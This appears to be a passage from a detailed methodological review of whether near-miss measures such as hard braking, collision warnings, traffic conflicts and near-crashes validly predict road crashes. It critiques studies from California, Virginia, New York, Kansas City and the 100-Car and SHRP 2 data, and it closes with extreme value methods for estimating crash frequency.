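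Li, Shahane and colleagues describe both results as statistically significant, which means that a true coefficient of zero would be unlikely to produce them, not that the effect is large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 1,000 Californian segments instead of 100,000, the standard error would have been about 0.07 and a coefficient of 0.02 would have been indistinguishable from zero. The reported standard errors are probably too small, because neighbouring segments share much of their traffic and so aren't independent.

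In the same Californian model, the presence of a ramp is associated with about 3.5 times the crash rate, and a hundredfold increase in hard braking with only about 10% more crashes. An engineer in California would therefore learn much more about crash rates from a road map than from the braking data. The braking data are more useful in Virginia, where a tenfold increase in braking is associated with 70% more crashes.

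The paper suggests that local traffic, infrastructure and driving behaviour explain the difference between the states. It also groups road segments into tenths by braking rate and plots each group's average crash rate, which rises clearly with braking rate in both states. But averaging hides the scatter between individual segments, and the plots separate road types without adjusting for ramps or lanes. A clear slope can therefore appear in the plots even when the coefficient in the full model is very small.

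Arora and Li's case study is a short stretch of Californian freeway where traffic merges between US-101 and 880. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average braking rate for the state's freeways. They treat the match as validation, but they present the site as the freeway segment with the highest crash rate, so its crash record singled it out. A fairer check would start from the braking data and count how many of the thousand or so Californian segments in the top 1% for braking also have high crash rates. The fitted coefficient implies only 9% more crashes for 70 times the braking.

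The data also cover different periods. All the braking data are from September 2025, the crashes go back a decade, and the traffic volumes are estimates from two recent months. Nearly all the crashes happened before the braking was recorded. Li, Shahane and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship can therefore only reflect things that stay much the same for years, such as road layout. The timing also means that the study cannot show that braking is a "leading" indicator, one that rises before crashes do. A single month gives a noisy braking rate for a quiet road. Noise in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero, so the true relationship may be stronger than the estimated 0.02.

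Another often-quoted result is that 18 times as many segments had braking events as had reported crashes. This presumably compares one month of braking with one month of crashes, since the segments in the analysis averaged about ten crashes each over the decade. The result is good evidence of the braking data's coverage but not of their accuracy, because a count of passing cars would cover even more segments.

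Congestion is harder to rule out as an explanation. The model treats crashes as proportional to miles driven and has no term for stop-and-go traffic, which could easily cause both more hard braking and more rear-end crashes per mile. This wouldn't matter to an agency that only wants to find bad roads, but it would matter to one that already has congestion data and is deciding whether to buy braking data, which Google is adding to a product for road managers.

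*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) avoids the mismatch in periods by comparing braking and about 45,000 crashes on New Jersey interstates over the same six months of 2024. It divides the roads into one-mile segments and counts braking above a threshold of only about 1.8 m/s². Each additional braking event is associated with about 1% more crashes. This resembles the Californian result but is in different units. Compounded over 100 extra events, 1% per event gives 2.7 times as many crashes. Some of that increase may be due to traffic, because the predictor is a count of events, not a rate per mile driven. Matching the periods also creates a problem, because a crash causes a queue and drivers then brake hard at the back of it.

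### More than a traffic count

A near-miss measure is worth collecting if it predicts crashes better than traffic volume does, or improves predictions based on traffic volume. Xu, Gao and colleagues, in *Estimating Urban Traffic Safety and Analyzing Spatial Patterns*, tested this in New York by dividing streets into a grid of cells about 300 feet across. They counted as near-misses 59,277 warnings from Mobileye, a driver-assistance system that alerts drivers to an impending collision. It warns of a vehicle ahead at a time to collision of 2.7 s, and of a pedestrian or cyclist at 2 s. The warnings and crashes came from the same half of 2022.

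Warnings correlated with crashes at 0.43, more strongly than vehicle miles or any other variable the team tried. This is respectable, since even a perfect measure of risk would have reached only about 0.8. That limit follows from the argument above, because the cells averaged 1.43 crashes with a standard deviation of 2.02.

But the warnings may have tracked crashes better than vehicle miles did partly because they count traffic better. Traffic estimates for a single city block are crude, whereas every warning comes from a car that was there. Blocks where many equipped cars drive will have many warnings even if the driving is safe. Dividing the warnings by the miles those cars drove in each cell, as Google did for braking, would help show how much of the warnings' advantage comes from counting traffic.

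Simulated conflicts tracked crashes less closely than traffic volume did. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* reports a test, on 83 signalised junctions, of software that searches simulated traffic for conflicts. The simulated conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes recorded in insurance claims, while standard models using traffic volume explained 68%. The comparison was a little unfair because the simulations covered only the morning peak, while the volume models used whole days. Even so, a simulator calculates conflicts from the volumes, layout and signal timings that the user enters, so it would be surprising if they contained much information about real drivers that the volumes did not. The simulations also produced too few conflicts between vehicles crossing each other's paths.

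In Kansas City, Migletz, Glauz and Bauer compared conflicts with crashes of the matching type in eight groups, each a combination of a crash type and a class of junction. Conflicts correlated significantly with crashes in three groups, and traffic volume did so in five. With at most 14 junctions per group, these tests could easily miss a real relationship.

Conflicts clearly tracked crashes better than traffic volume did in one group, left turns across oncoming traffic at busy signalised junctions. The correlation with crashes was 0.59 for conflicts and −0.25 for traffic volume. Three of the 12 junctions had no such crashes, and all three had left-turn lanes on every approach. At two of them, observers saw less than one left-turn conflict a day. The conflict counts apparently reflected a difference in design that traffic counts could not.

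Leaving out conflicts that mostly reflect traffic can also help. *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* compares conflicts per vehicle with crashes per vehicle at eight T-junctions. The rank correlation was 0.79 without rear-end conflicts, which were numerous but led to few reported injuries. With only eight junctions, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.96. Dividing both counts by the same traffic figure can also create a correlation by itself, because an error in the traffic count pushes both rates in the same direction.

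Dozza used a different control for exposure. The study compared 30 near-crashes from instrumented bicycles with 77 moments of ordinary riding from the same project, which show where those cyclists spent their time. If near-crashes track crashes, they should be more likely than ordinary moments to occur in places where somebody has crashed. With places defined as areas of 12 by 20 metres, 4 of the 30 near-crashes (13%) and 8 of the 77 ordinary moments (10%) occurred where somebody has crashed, an odds ratio of 1.3. For areas three times as long and wide, the odds ratio was 1.1.

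Neither result was statistically significant, and the interval around the first ran from 0.1 to 3.6. Dozza sees a hint of the expected relationship, but the data are equally compatible with no relationship. Reliably detecting a difference between 13% and 10% would take nearly 2,000 events of each kind. The crash records also covered only crashes without another road user, while the near-crashes presumably included encounters with cars and pedestrians. The design is still good, and a study with a larger cycling dataset could reuse it.

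### Near-misses per crash

Several of these studies report the number of near-misses per crash. Xu and colleagues give 1,957 and suggest it as a benchmark for other cities, but the way it was derived makes it unsuitable for that.

The New York cells averaged about 31 warnings and 1.43 crashes, or 22 warnings per crash. In the regression, however, one extra crash goes with 135 *extra* warnings when the other variables stay the same. The team assumed that 10% of cars have driver assistance and that Mobileye has 69% of that market, and so estimated that 6.9% of the city's vehicles had the device. Dividing 135 by 0.069 gives 1,957. But a car can have Mobileye equipment without sending its warnings to anyone. If only 1% of vehicles were reporting, the same data would give 13,500.

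Braking data have produced other ratios. *Correlating Hard-Braking Activity with Crash Occurrences on Interstate Construction Projects in Indiana*, a study of 23 motorway work zones in the summer of 2019, found about one crash per mile for every 147 hard-braking events. Put side by side, the figures span almost five orders of magnitude:

| Source | Event counted | Events per crash |
|---|---|---|
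| 100-Car study | Near-crash confirmed on video | 11 |
| Xu and colleagues | Collision warning, simple average | 22 |
| Xu and colleagues | Collision warning, regression, scaled to all vehicles | 1,957 |
| Indiana work zones | Hard braking | 147 |
| Li, Shahane and colleagues | Braking above 3 m/s², by road type | 300 to 4,300 |
| Migletz, Glauz and Bauer | Left-turn or crossing conflict | 1,400 to 5,400 |
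| FHWA's SSAM test | Simulated conflict | 20,000 |
| Migletz, Glauz and Bauer | Same-direction conflict at signals | 380,000 to 700,000 |

Studies differ as much in what they count as a crash as in what they count as a near-miss. The 100-Car Study counted any contact, the SSAM test used insurance claims, and the Kansas City team kept only 319 of 1,292 reported crashes, because the rest happened at night, at weekends, on wet roads or in ways that matched no usable conflict type. A looser definition of a near-miss raises the ratio of near-misses to crashes, while a looser definition of a crash lowers it. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2026 Safe Mobility Conference Proceedings* (2026), Soheil Keshavarz of the University of Washington notes that near-misses still have no universally accepted working definition, so these ratios are unlikely to converge soon.

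Even when one team used one set of definitions, the ratio of conflicts to crashes varied greatly between types of conflict. At the busy signalised junctions in Kansas City, same-direction conflicts outnumbered left-turn conflicts by 45 to 1, but left-turn crashes outnumbered same-direction crashes by 6 to 1. If an agency added all the conflicts together, almost all of the total would be same-direction conflicts, which seldom end in a crash.

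### Ranking roads and forecasting crashes

An agency choosing which roads to repair first only needs to rank them correctly, and a measure can do that even if it doesn't show how much their crash rates differ. In the Californian averages, local roads have more hard braking and more crashes per mile than controlled-access highways, but their braking rate is ten times as high and their crash rate is only one and a half times as high.

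In the SSAM test, the rank correlation between simulated conflicts and crashes was 0.463. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions once suitably rescaled, about three in ten of the junctions in the worst tenth for conflicts would also be in the worst tenth for crashes, compared with one in ten by chance. An agency could use the conflict ranking to decide where to send an inspector, but it would be a poor basis for rebuilding a junction. Some of the disagreement between the two rankings is due to random variation in the crash counts.

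Defining near-misses more narrowly may improve the ranking. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of hard braking with four and a half years of rear-end crashes at eight signalised junctions. The rank correlation was strong, particularly for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line, possibly because drivers brake near the line for every red light, while hard braking further back suggests that a queue has surprised them.

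Forecasting the number of crashes from near-misses requires a stable ratio between the two, and Google's coefficients are evidence against one. If the ratio were constant, doubling the braking would double the crashes, and the coefficient would be 1. The estimates were 0.23 and 0.02. Noise in the braking data could explain part of the gap, but to reduce a true value of 1 to 0.02, it would have to make up about 98% of the variation in braking that the model's other variables don't explain. Methods that extrapolate from the closest near-misses to crashes are meant to work without a fixed ratio.

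Migletz, Glauz and Bauer argued that correlation was the wrong test because crash counts fluctuate from year to year. They asked instead whether conflicts could estimate a junction's expected number of crashes as precisely as its crash history could. Ezra Hauer, a consultant to the project, developed the idea further. Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, proposed a definition of validity, a statistical method for measuring it, and a standard for comparing the many versions of the technique.

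The Kansas City team tried this on eight junctions that they had set aside. They calculated crashes per conflict at the other junctions, multiplied by the conflicts at these eight, and compared the results with the crashes of 1982:

| Forecast for the eight junctions | Crashes |
|---|---|
| From conflicts | 18.2 |
| From the previous three years of crashes | 19.6 |
| From the average of the other junctions in each class | 10 |
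| Actual number in 1982 | 20 |

The third row is not in the original report but follows from its tables. It matters because a forecast can get a total right without any information about individual junctions. Here the class average would have been badly wrong, so the conflict counts did improve the forecast. But nearly all of the improvement came from left turns at two busy junctions, where the class average implies 2.5 crashes, the conflict counts implied 10.4, and 11 happened.

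The forecasts for those two junctions were much less accurate when considered separately. Conflicts predicted 3.9 left-turn crashes at one and 6.5 at the other, but the actual numbers were 9 and 2. Over all 16 combinations of junction and crash type, crash history gave the closer forecast nine times and conflicts six times, with one tie. Conflicts did reasonably well for four days of observation against three years of crash records, but the sample is too small to show that the two methods are equally good.

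An agency that has both kinds of data can combine the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. At the first of those junctions, the estimate from conflicts was 3.88 left-turn crashes a year, with a variance of 12.5, and the estimate from crash history was 8.33, with a variance of 2.34. The combined estimate is 7.63, with a variance of 1.97. The conflicts receive only 16% of the weight because the estimate from three years of crashes has a much lower variance. They would receive more at a new junction or one with few recorded crashes.

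Forty years later, Oregon is repeating the comparison with automated video analysis. Oregon DOT's *Evaluation Of The Relationship Between Near Misses And Crash Outcomes At Intersections* (2025) had a completion date of 30 September 2026. Neither that project entry nor the catalogue record for its *SPR project quarterly progress report* (2025) contains results. A proposed follow-up, Oregon DOT's *Evaluating Transportation Safety using Surrogate Safety Measures from Connected Vehicles*, would compare hard braking and other events from connected cars with the near-misses observed in the first project and with the state's crash records. This could help show whether hard braking tracks crashes because it captures near-misses or because both are more common on busy and awkward roads.

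## Checking whether near-misses have the same causes as crashes

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two kinds of event must have similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly associated. They tested these conditions on the 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes in the 100-Car study, using about 17,000 randomly chosen six-second stretches of ordinary driving as a baseline. Event counts can't show causes directly, so they compared how often suspected causes, such as drowsiness or a wet road, were present in each kind of event.

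### Causes and frequencies in the 100-Car study

The average crash involved 2.04 of six contributing factors (distraction, road surface, traffic density, lighting, weather and blocked views). The average near-crash involved 2.14, a difference that chance could easily explain. But crashes with a vehicle ahead involved significantly more factors than the matching near-crashes, 2.93 against 2.27. Guo and colleagues found no contributing factor that occurred only in crashes and concluded that nothing in the data suggests crashes and near-crashes have different causes.

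The lack of factors found only in crashes is weak evidence that crashes and near-crashes have the same causes, because 761 near-crashes will include some examples of anything as common as rain or darkness. The study's more detailed list of what triggered each event does include a few triggers found only in crashes. For example, in four crashes another driver hit a participant's car that had been stopped for more than two seconds, and no near-crash began that way.

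For the second condition, the team fitted a Poisson regression to 234 drivers:

log *λ* = −2.31 + 0.21*x*,

where *x* is a driver's number of near-crashes and *λ* the expected number of crashes. Each further near-crash goes with e^0.21, or 1.23, times the crash frequency. The model gives a driver with no near-crashes an expected 0.10 crashes, and a driver with ten an expected 0.81.

The regression has no term for mileage, which is a serious gap in this study. More than half of the drivers were family and friends who borrowed the car now and then, and someone who drove it twice had little chance of either kind of event. Some of the 1.23 must simply reflect time at the wheel. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, adds that a single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could explain most or all of the link between a driver's crashes and near-crashes, even if the two had different causes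 in general. (Knipling quotes the 0.21 as a correlation, but it is the regression coefficient.)

Guo and colleagues also plotted crashes against near-crashes for different kinds of weather, lighting, road surface and road alignment. Straight lines fitted the points extremely well, with *R*² values of 0.97 to 0.99. But the road-surface data show how little that means:

| Surface | Crashes | Near-crashes | Crashes per near-crash |
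|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 51 | 654 | 0.08 |
| Wet | 13 | 98 | 0.13 |
| Icy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Snowy | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

A line fitted to these four points has an *R*² of 0.99, although the ratio in the last column varies more than tenfold. The line fits well because people do most of their driving on dry roads, so the dry point lies far from the others and largely determines the line. Plotting crashes against the amount of ordinary driving on each surface would presumably give a similar fit, since about 90% of the baseline samples were on dry roads.

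### Where the ratio changes

A stricter test is whether the ratio of crashes to near-crashes stays constant across conditions. The ratio failed this test for three of the seven characteristics the team examined: road surface, road alignment and traffic density. It was 0.08 on straight, level roads and 0.13 on level bends. It was 0.17 in free-flowing traffic, 0.04 in denser, steady traffic and 0.10 in the worst congestion.

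Guo and colleagues suggest that poor conditions leave less room for mistakes, so an error a driver could correct on a dry, straight road ends in a crash on a wet bend. Denser traffic causes more near-crashes because cars encounter each other more often, but drivers may also pay more attention in it.

The ratio did not differ significantly by gender, age, lighting or weather. But with only 69 crashes, these tests could miss large differences, and the team advises against assuming a constant ratio.

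A larger dataset did reveal a difference by age. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, calculated rates for events in which the participant was at fault:

| Age | Crashes per million miles | Near-crashes per million miles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 23.5 | 185.2 | 208.8 |
| 20–24 | 17.9 | 156.8 | 174.7 |
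| 35–54 | 3.9 | 103.2 | 107.1 |
| 70 and over | 23.1 | 73.0 | 96.1 |

Drivers over 70 crashed almost six times as often per mile as the middle-aged group but had 29% fewer near-crashes. Adding the two kinds of event together would make the over-70s look like the safest drivers in the table. Teenagers' crash rate was six times that of middle-aged drivers, but their near-crash rate was only 1.8 times as high, so near-crashes greatly understate the gap between the two groups.

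Older drivers may be less able to avoid a crash once a situation becomes dangerous. In rear-end near-crashes, they started braking at a mean time to collision of 3.0 s, compared with 4.0 s for middle-aged drivers. Seacrist and colleagues accept that near-crashes may not be a valid guide to older drivers' injury crashes.

Researchers can also try to model the ratio instead of assuming it is constant. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* (2012) treats it as a probability that depends on the context and the event, and estimates it with logistic regression. The predicted number of crashes matched the observed number reasonably well. But the data, from an American naturalistic study, included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes, which is too few crashes to reliably estimate the effects of more than one or two predictors.

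### How pooling changes a risk estimate

Many naturalistic studies pool crashes and near-crashes to get a more precise odds ratio, which compares how common a factor is in these events with how common it is in ordinary driving. To calculate it, researchers divide the number of events with the factor by the number without it, do the same for samples of ordinary driving, and divide the first result by the second.

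Suppose there are *k*₁ near-crashes per crash when the factor is present and *k*₀ when it is absent. Pooling then multiplies the crash-only odds ratio by

(1 + *k*₁) / (1 + *k*₀).

If *k*₁ and *k*₀ are equal, this is 1 and the estimate stays the same. If the factor makes a dangerous moment more likely to end in a crash, *k*₁ is smaller than *k*₀ and pooling lowers the estimate.

An example with invented numbers:

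| | With the factor | Without it | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 100 | 900 | | |
| Crashes | 30 | 70 | 3.86 | 2.40 to 6.20 |
| Near-crashes | 200 | 800 | 2.25 | 1.74 to 2.91 |
| Crashes and near-crashes pooled | 230 | 870 | 2.38 | 1.85 to 3.06 |

The pooled interval is about a third as wide as the crash-only interval, but it excludes the crash-only estimate of 3.86. There are 6.7 near-crashes per crash with the factor and 11.4 without it, so the multiplier is 0.62. If the near-crashes had split 300 to 700, the same proportion as the crashes, pooling would have left the estimate at 3.86 and narrowed the interval to between 3.02 and 4.92.

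A confidence interval accounts for random error but not for bias. Adding more near-crashes to this example would pull the estimate towards 2.25 and make the interval even narrower. If the true odds ratio is 3.86, pooling is worthwhile only when the bias is smaller than the random error that pooling removes. With this many events, pooling improves the estimate, judged by mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, only if it lowers the odds ratio by less than about 19%. Here it lowers the odds ratio by 38%.

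The pooled interval excludes the crash-only estimate, but this does not prove bias, because the crash-only estimate is itself uncertain. Comparing crashes directly with near-crashes is a better check. In the example, the factor is present in 30% of crashes and 20% of near-crashes, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

Guo and colleagues calculated crash-only and pooled odds ratios for five factors in the 100-Car data. The near-crash column follows from their counts:

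| Factor | Crashes alone | Near-crashes alone | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94 to 12.87) | 4.08 | 4.32 (3.48 to 5.36) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling | 5.58 (2.23 to 13.98) | 4.17 | 4.29 (3.11 to 5.91) |
| Road surface not dry | 3.11 (1.81 to 5.33) | 1.44 | 1.56 (1.28 to 1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89 to 3.63) | 1.06 | 1.12 (0.87 to 1.44) |
| Darkness, dawn or dusk | 1.40 (0.86 to 2.28) | 1.20 | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |

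Pooling crashes with near-crashes lowered the risk estimate every time. The effect of lighting was statistically significant in the pooled data but not in the crashes alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that pooling gives conservative results, meaning that a factor that looks dangerous in the pooled data is at least that dangerous in crashes. For drowsiness, road surface and weather, the confidence interval from the pooled data excludes the estimate from crashes alone. But when crashes are compared directly with near-crashes, only road surface differs by clearly more than chance would explain.

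Their data on traffic density show that the conclusion doesn't always hold. Traffic was heavier than free-flowing in 28 of the 69 crashes but in 517 of the 761 near-crashes. Pooling the two would therefore make the odds ratio for heavier traffic 2.8 times the crash-only figure, whatever the baseline. A researcher who took the pooled figure as a lower bound would greatly exaggerate the risk of crashing in heavier traffic.

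Even when pooling crashes with near-misses lowers the estimate, it can hide a real risk. In a hypothetical example from the same work, distraction has an odds ratio of 4 in crashes alone, but pooling reduces it to 1.43, with an interval of 0.77 to 2.63. Because that interval includes 1, an analyst using the pooled data could not rule out that distraction makes no difference.

### Drivers who don't react

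The clearest difference between the crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car study was whether the participant reacted:

| Type of event | Crashes with a reaction | Near-crashes with a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 45 of 68 (66%) | 723 of 760 (95%) |
| Conflict with a vehicle ahead | 5 of 14 (36%) | 377 of 377 (100%) |
| Conflict with a vehicle behind | 5 of 12 (42%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Single vehicle | 20 of 22 (91%) | 47 of 48 (98%) |

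Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a near-crash requires somebody to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre. When a car closes on the one ahead, usually only the driver behind can prevent contact, so a figure of 100% is unsurprising. Seacrist and colleagues found an even larger gap in SHRP 2, where the odds that the driver made an evasive manoeuvre were 61 times as high in near-crashes as in crashes. They warn that this gap may be entirely due to the project detecting near-crashes from sudden movements of the participant's car.

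Guo and colleagues argue that a driver's failure to react before a crash isn't evidence that crashes and near-misses have different causes. They define causes as what creates the danger, such as inattention or an icy road. The driver's last response comes afterwards and determines how the event ends. Two drivers might look away from the road for the same reason and the same length of time, but only one might brake soon enough to avoid a crash.

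Knipling objects that crash investigators routinely count absent or faulty reactions as causes. Three of the four main categories in a standard classification of driver errors involve such reactions: being asleep or otherwise incapable, failing to notice a threat, and carrying out a manoeuvre badly. These three categories made up 65% of the known driver errors in a national study of serious truck crashes and 63% in a national study of crashes more generally.

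Whether the argument of Guo and colleagues holds depends on whether the factor affects the reaction as well as the danger. For a factor *F*,

*P*(crash | *F*) = *P*(danger | *F*) × *P*(crash | danger, *F*).

Near-crashes mostly measure the first term on the right. If *F* leaves the second term unchanged, near-crashes give the right relative risk and the missing reactions don't matter. A driver who often follows too closely but is otherwise alert might fit this description. Drowsiness probably doesn't, because it makes drivers drift into danger and also slows or prevents their response. In the 100-Car data, 12.6% of the events involving drowsy drivers were crashes, compared with 7.6% of the others. This difference is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance, and the data may exaggerate it by omitting near-crashes in which a drowsy driver did nothing and was lucky.

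The argument fails for a model that must predict the crash itself. Such a model has to estimate the whole product, and much of the second term depends on whether the driver reacts. In the table above, the driver reacted in 382 of the 391 lead-vehicle events, and five of those 382 (1.3%) ended in a crash, as did all nine events without a reaction. A model that used near-crashes as examples of danger could learn what a closing gap looks like. It could not learn from lead-vehicle near-crashes how drivers behave just before failing to react, because the driver reacted in every one.

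The missing reaction matters less for a system that only has to recognise when a driver must brake immediately. But it would also sound an alarm for drivers who were about to brake anyway, so a designer who wants few unnecessary alarms still needs to predict the reaction.

Crashes in which the driver did react look more like near-crashes that went slightly further. Seacrist and colleagues compared 23 crashes and 853 near-crashes in which the driver was doing something else, such as using a phone, and then made an evasive manoeuvre. The mean time to collision when braking began was above 2.7 s in the near-crashes and below 2.7 s in the crashes. Every driver in this comparison reacted, so a shortage of near-crashes without a reaction can't explain the result. Drivers had been doing something else in about the same proportion of crashes as near-crashes.

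### Rear-end crashes and rear-end near-crashes

Restricting the comparison to one type of crash might remove most of these differences. Guo and colleagues hoped that the ratio would become constant within narrower groups once SHRP 2 had supplied more data. Knipling is much more sceptical but accepts that specific near-misses could model specific crashes, such as hard braking for forward collisions in traffic.

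Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, examined events from the 100-Car data in which the participant's car hit, or almost hit, the vehicle ahead. They developed two methods to measure the bias that comes from how researchers select near-crashes. Both methods use extreme value statistics, which describe the tail of a distribution, and both showed a severe discrepancy between the near-crashes and the crashes.

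Surprisingly, Jonasson and Rootzén conclude that the crashes, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety, possibly because many of the crashes were minor. In the study's records, 11 of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead were not reported to the police, and six of those 11 were light contacts, the mildest category. A safety engineer could easily learn more from a near-crash at motorway speed than from a bump in a queue.

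The crashes and near-crashes also began differently. The vehicle ahead had stopped in 14 of the 15 crashes but in only 127 of the 380 near-crashes. It was slowing down in another 160 near-crashes but in none of the crashes. Guo and colleagues explain that a slowing vehicle leaves the following driver more margin for error than a stopped one. A model trained on these near-crashes would learn mostly from cases of vehicles slowing down or cutting in, but most of the crashes it had to predict would involve stopped vehicles.

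There were eight crashes and 334 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead on dry roads, and seven crashes and 46 near-crashes on other surfaces. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes was therefore about six times as high when the road was not dry, compared with about twice as high for all types of event together. Measured against the study's baseline samples, the odds ratio for a road that isn't dry is 7.7 for these crashes and 1.2 for the near-crashes.

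Fifteen crashes give a very wide interval, from 2.8 to 21, but even its lower end is well above the near-crash estimate. A plausible physical reason for the difference is that a driver on a wet road may brake as early and press the pedal as hard as on a dry one, and still not stop in time. Near-crashes can show how often drivers have to brake hard in the rain, but they leave out the times when braking hard wasn't enough.

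### Different crashes have different causes

In *The Heterogeneity Principle*, Knipling and af Wåhlberg object to treating near-crashes as representative of crashes in general. They argue that crashes differ "horizontally", between types such as rear-end collisions and road departures, and "vertically", between levels of severity. A set of near-crashes can therefore match one group of crashes and badly misrepresent another. They want researchers to assume that the causes differ until someone shows otherwise.

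Their main evidence on crash types comes from two national investigations, one of crashes in general and one of truck crashes. For each, they sorted the main causes of at-fault crashes into nine categories and compared the percentages for single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes. The correlation between the two types was −0.35 in the general study and −0.15 in the truck study. Between the two studies, the correlation was 0.67 for single-vehicle crashes and 0.75 for multi-vehicle crashes. Nine categories are few for a correlation, but the contrast is large. A dataset with the wrong mix of types will probably give the wrong mix of causes too.

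By their count, 54% of the 100-Car crashes involved a single vehicle (including collisions with objects and parked cars), compared with only 8% of the near-crashes. They consider this difference enough on its own to disprove the claim that near-crashes are representative.

The 54% single-vehicle share of crashes depends heavily on trivial contacts, however. Of the 24 crashes the study classed as single-vehicle, 18 were light contacts or tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb. Leaving out the mildest category of every crash type reduces the share to 36%. Only two of the 12 crashes reported to the police (17%) were single-vehicle, which is too few to establish a figure. Still, much of the disparity evidently comes from events too minor to need a near-miss model to prevent them.

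SHRP 2, which recorded more crashes, shows a similar pattern. The first two columns below are Insurance Institute for Highway Safety figures that Knipling and af Wåhlberg quote. The third is calculated from rates that Seacrist and colleagues published for at-fault near-crashes in four age groups, so its selection is slightly different.

| Type | 597 minor contacts | 98 most severe crashes | 2,916 near-crashes |
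|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 12% | 54% | 75% |
| Road departure | 64% | 12% | 4% |

The near-crashes resemble the severe crashes in type much more than they resemble the minor ones. Comparing them with all recorded contacts would show a poor match, partly because most of those contacts were so slight. This supports the argument that researchers must say which crashes they want to predict. It also weakens the argument that near-crashes are necessarily less similar to serious crashes than minor crashes are.

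The similarity in causes between near-misses and crashes may not extend to the worst crashes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite estimates that drivers were drowsy in 3% of crashes without injury, 8% of those with injuries and 15% of fatal ones. An Australian study found extreme or illegal behaviour in 66% of fatal car crashes and 18% of non-fatal ones. In US data, single-vehicle crashes, rural roads, alcohol and speeding become more common as severity rises. Injury and fatal crashes are 22% of US crashes but account for 91% of the total harm, so a model that works only for milder crashes would miss the ones that cause most of the harm.

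Trucks provide a comparison with serious crashes. Knipling sets 915 events from instrumented trucks, mostly evasive manoeuvres, beside crashes from the national truck study that killed or injured someone:

| Characteristic | Instrumented-truck events | Serious truck crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver made no avoidance manoeuvre | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
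| Truck at fault | 80.9% | 55.3% |
| Truck driver asleep, as the main cause | 0.1% | 3.8% |

Only one of the 915 events had a sleeping driver as its main cause. In another study, of 3,270 truck events, the relative risk was 1.9 times as high when observers rated the driver as *less* fatigued. Alert drivers plausibly brake and swerve more, and so set off more triggers, but a researcher who used those events as a stand-in for crashes would instead conclude that tired drivers are safer.

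Researchers also control the mix of events through the triggers they choose. Knipling describes a truck study that added 1,118 unintentional lane deviations to capture more cases of fatigue. Earlier work had found that 77.5% of such deviations involved distraction, so including them may have changed the dataset without adding much data on tired drivers.

*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, published in July 2026, is the most recent test and addresses the objection about severity. It compared the contributing factors and event characteristics of its 2,000 rated near-crashes with those of crashes at four severity levels and samples of ordinary driving. It also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to find which variables were predictive.

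The study supports using near-crashes in models of moderate- and high-severity events. This is more useful than a claim about near-crashes in general because modellers can use it to decide which events to keep. But it doesn't settle whether near-crashes and crashes have the same causes. Raters are likely to call a near-crash severe because the vehicles were fast and close, so a random forest could separate severe near-crashes from ordinary driving by speed and distance alone. The comparison of contributing factors is better evidence, although a factor can be equally common in crashes and near-crashes and still affect the driver's chance of avoiding a crash.

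The study leaves a gap for the most extreme crashes, and naturalistic data will not easily fill it. All of SHRP 2 covered too few miles to expect even one death, so researchers would have to compare its near-crashes with fatal crashes from police records and crash investigations.

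## Estimating crash frequency from near-misses alone

The number of near-misses per crash varies so much between roads, conditions and drivers that an agency can't use a figure from elsewhere. With extreme value theory, it can estimate the number for one site without crash records. This branch of statistics describes the tails of distributions, and engineers use it to decide how high a sea wall should be when they have only a few decades of tide measurements. Applied to traffic, it treats a crash as a near-miss whose margin reached zero. The analyst measures how quickly near-misses become rarer as the margin shrinks, then extends that trend to a margin of zero to estimate the probability of a crash.

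### Fitting the tail

The margin is usually time to collision (TTC) or post-encroachment time (PET). Analysts reverse its sign so that the closest events have the largest values, and contact is at zero. They then choose the extreme events in one of two ways.

The block maxima method divides a recording into equal blocks, such as 15 minutes, and keeps the closest event in each. If each block contains many independent events from the same distribution, the largest values approximately follow a generalised extreme value distribution, under mild conditions on the original distribution. The probability that the largest value in a block is at most *z* is

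*F*(*z*) = exp{−[1 + *ξ*(*z* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*)}.

The location *μ* describes where the block maxima tend to lie, the scale *σ* how widely they spread, and the shape *ξ* how quickly the tail thins out. The probability of a crash in a block is 1 − *F*(0). A year has about 35,000 blocks of 15 minutes, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 per block means about 3.5 crashes a year.

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every event closer than a threshold of *u* seconds. The amounts by which events pass a strict enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that one of these events ends in contact is then

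*P*(contact) = (1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

or e^(−*u*/*σ*) when *ξ* is 0. Multiplying by the number of such events in a year gives the expected number of crashes. The scale differs from the one in the first method, but the shape is the same in theory.

Very close events remain fairly common when the shape parameter *ξ* is positive. The tail ends *σ*/|*ξ*| seconds past the threshold when *ξ* is negative, and if that point comes before contact, the model predicts that crashes are impossible.

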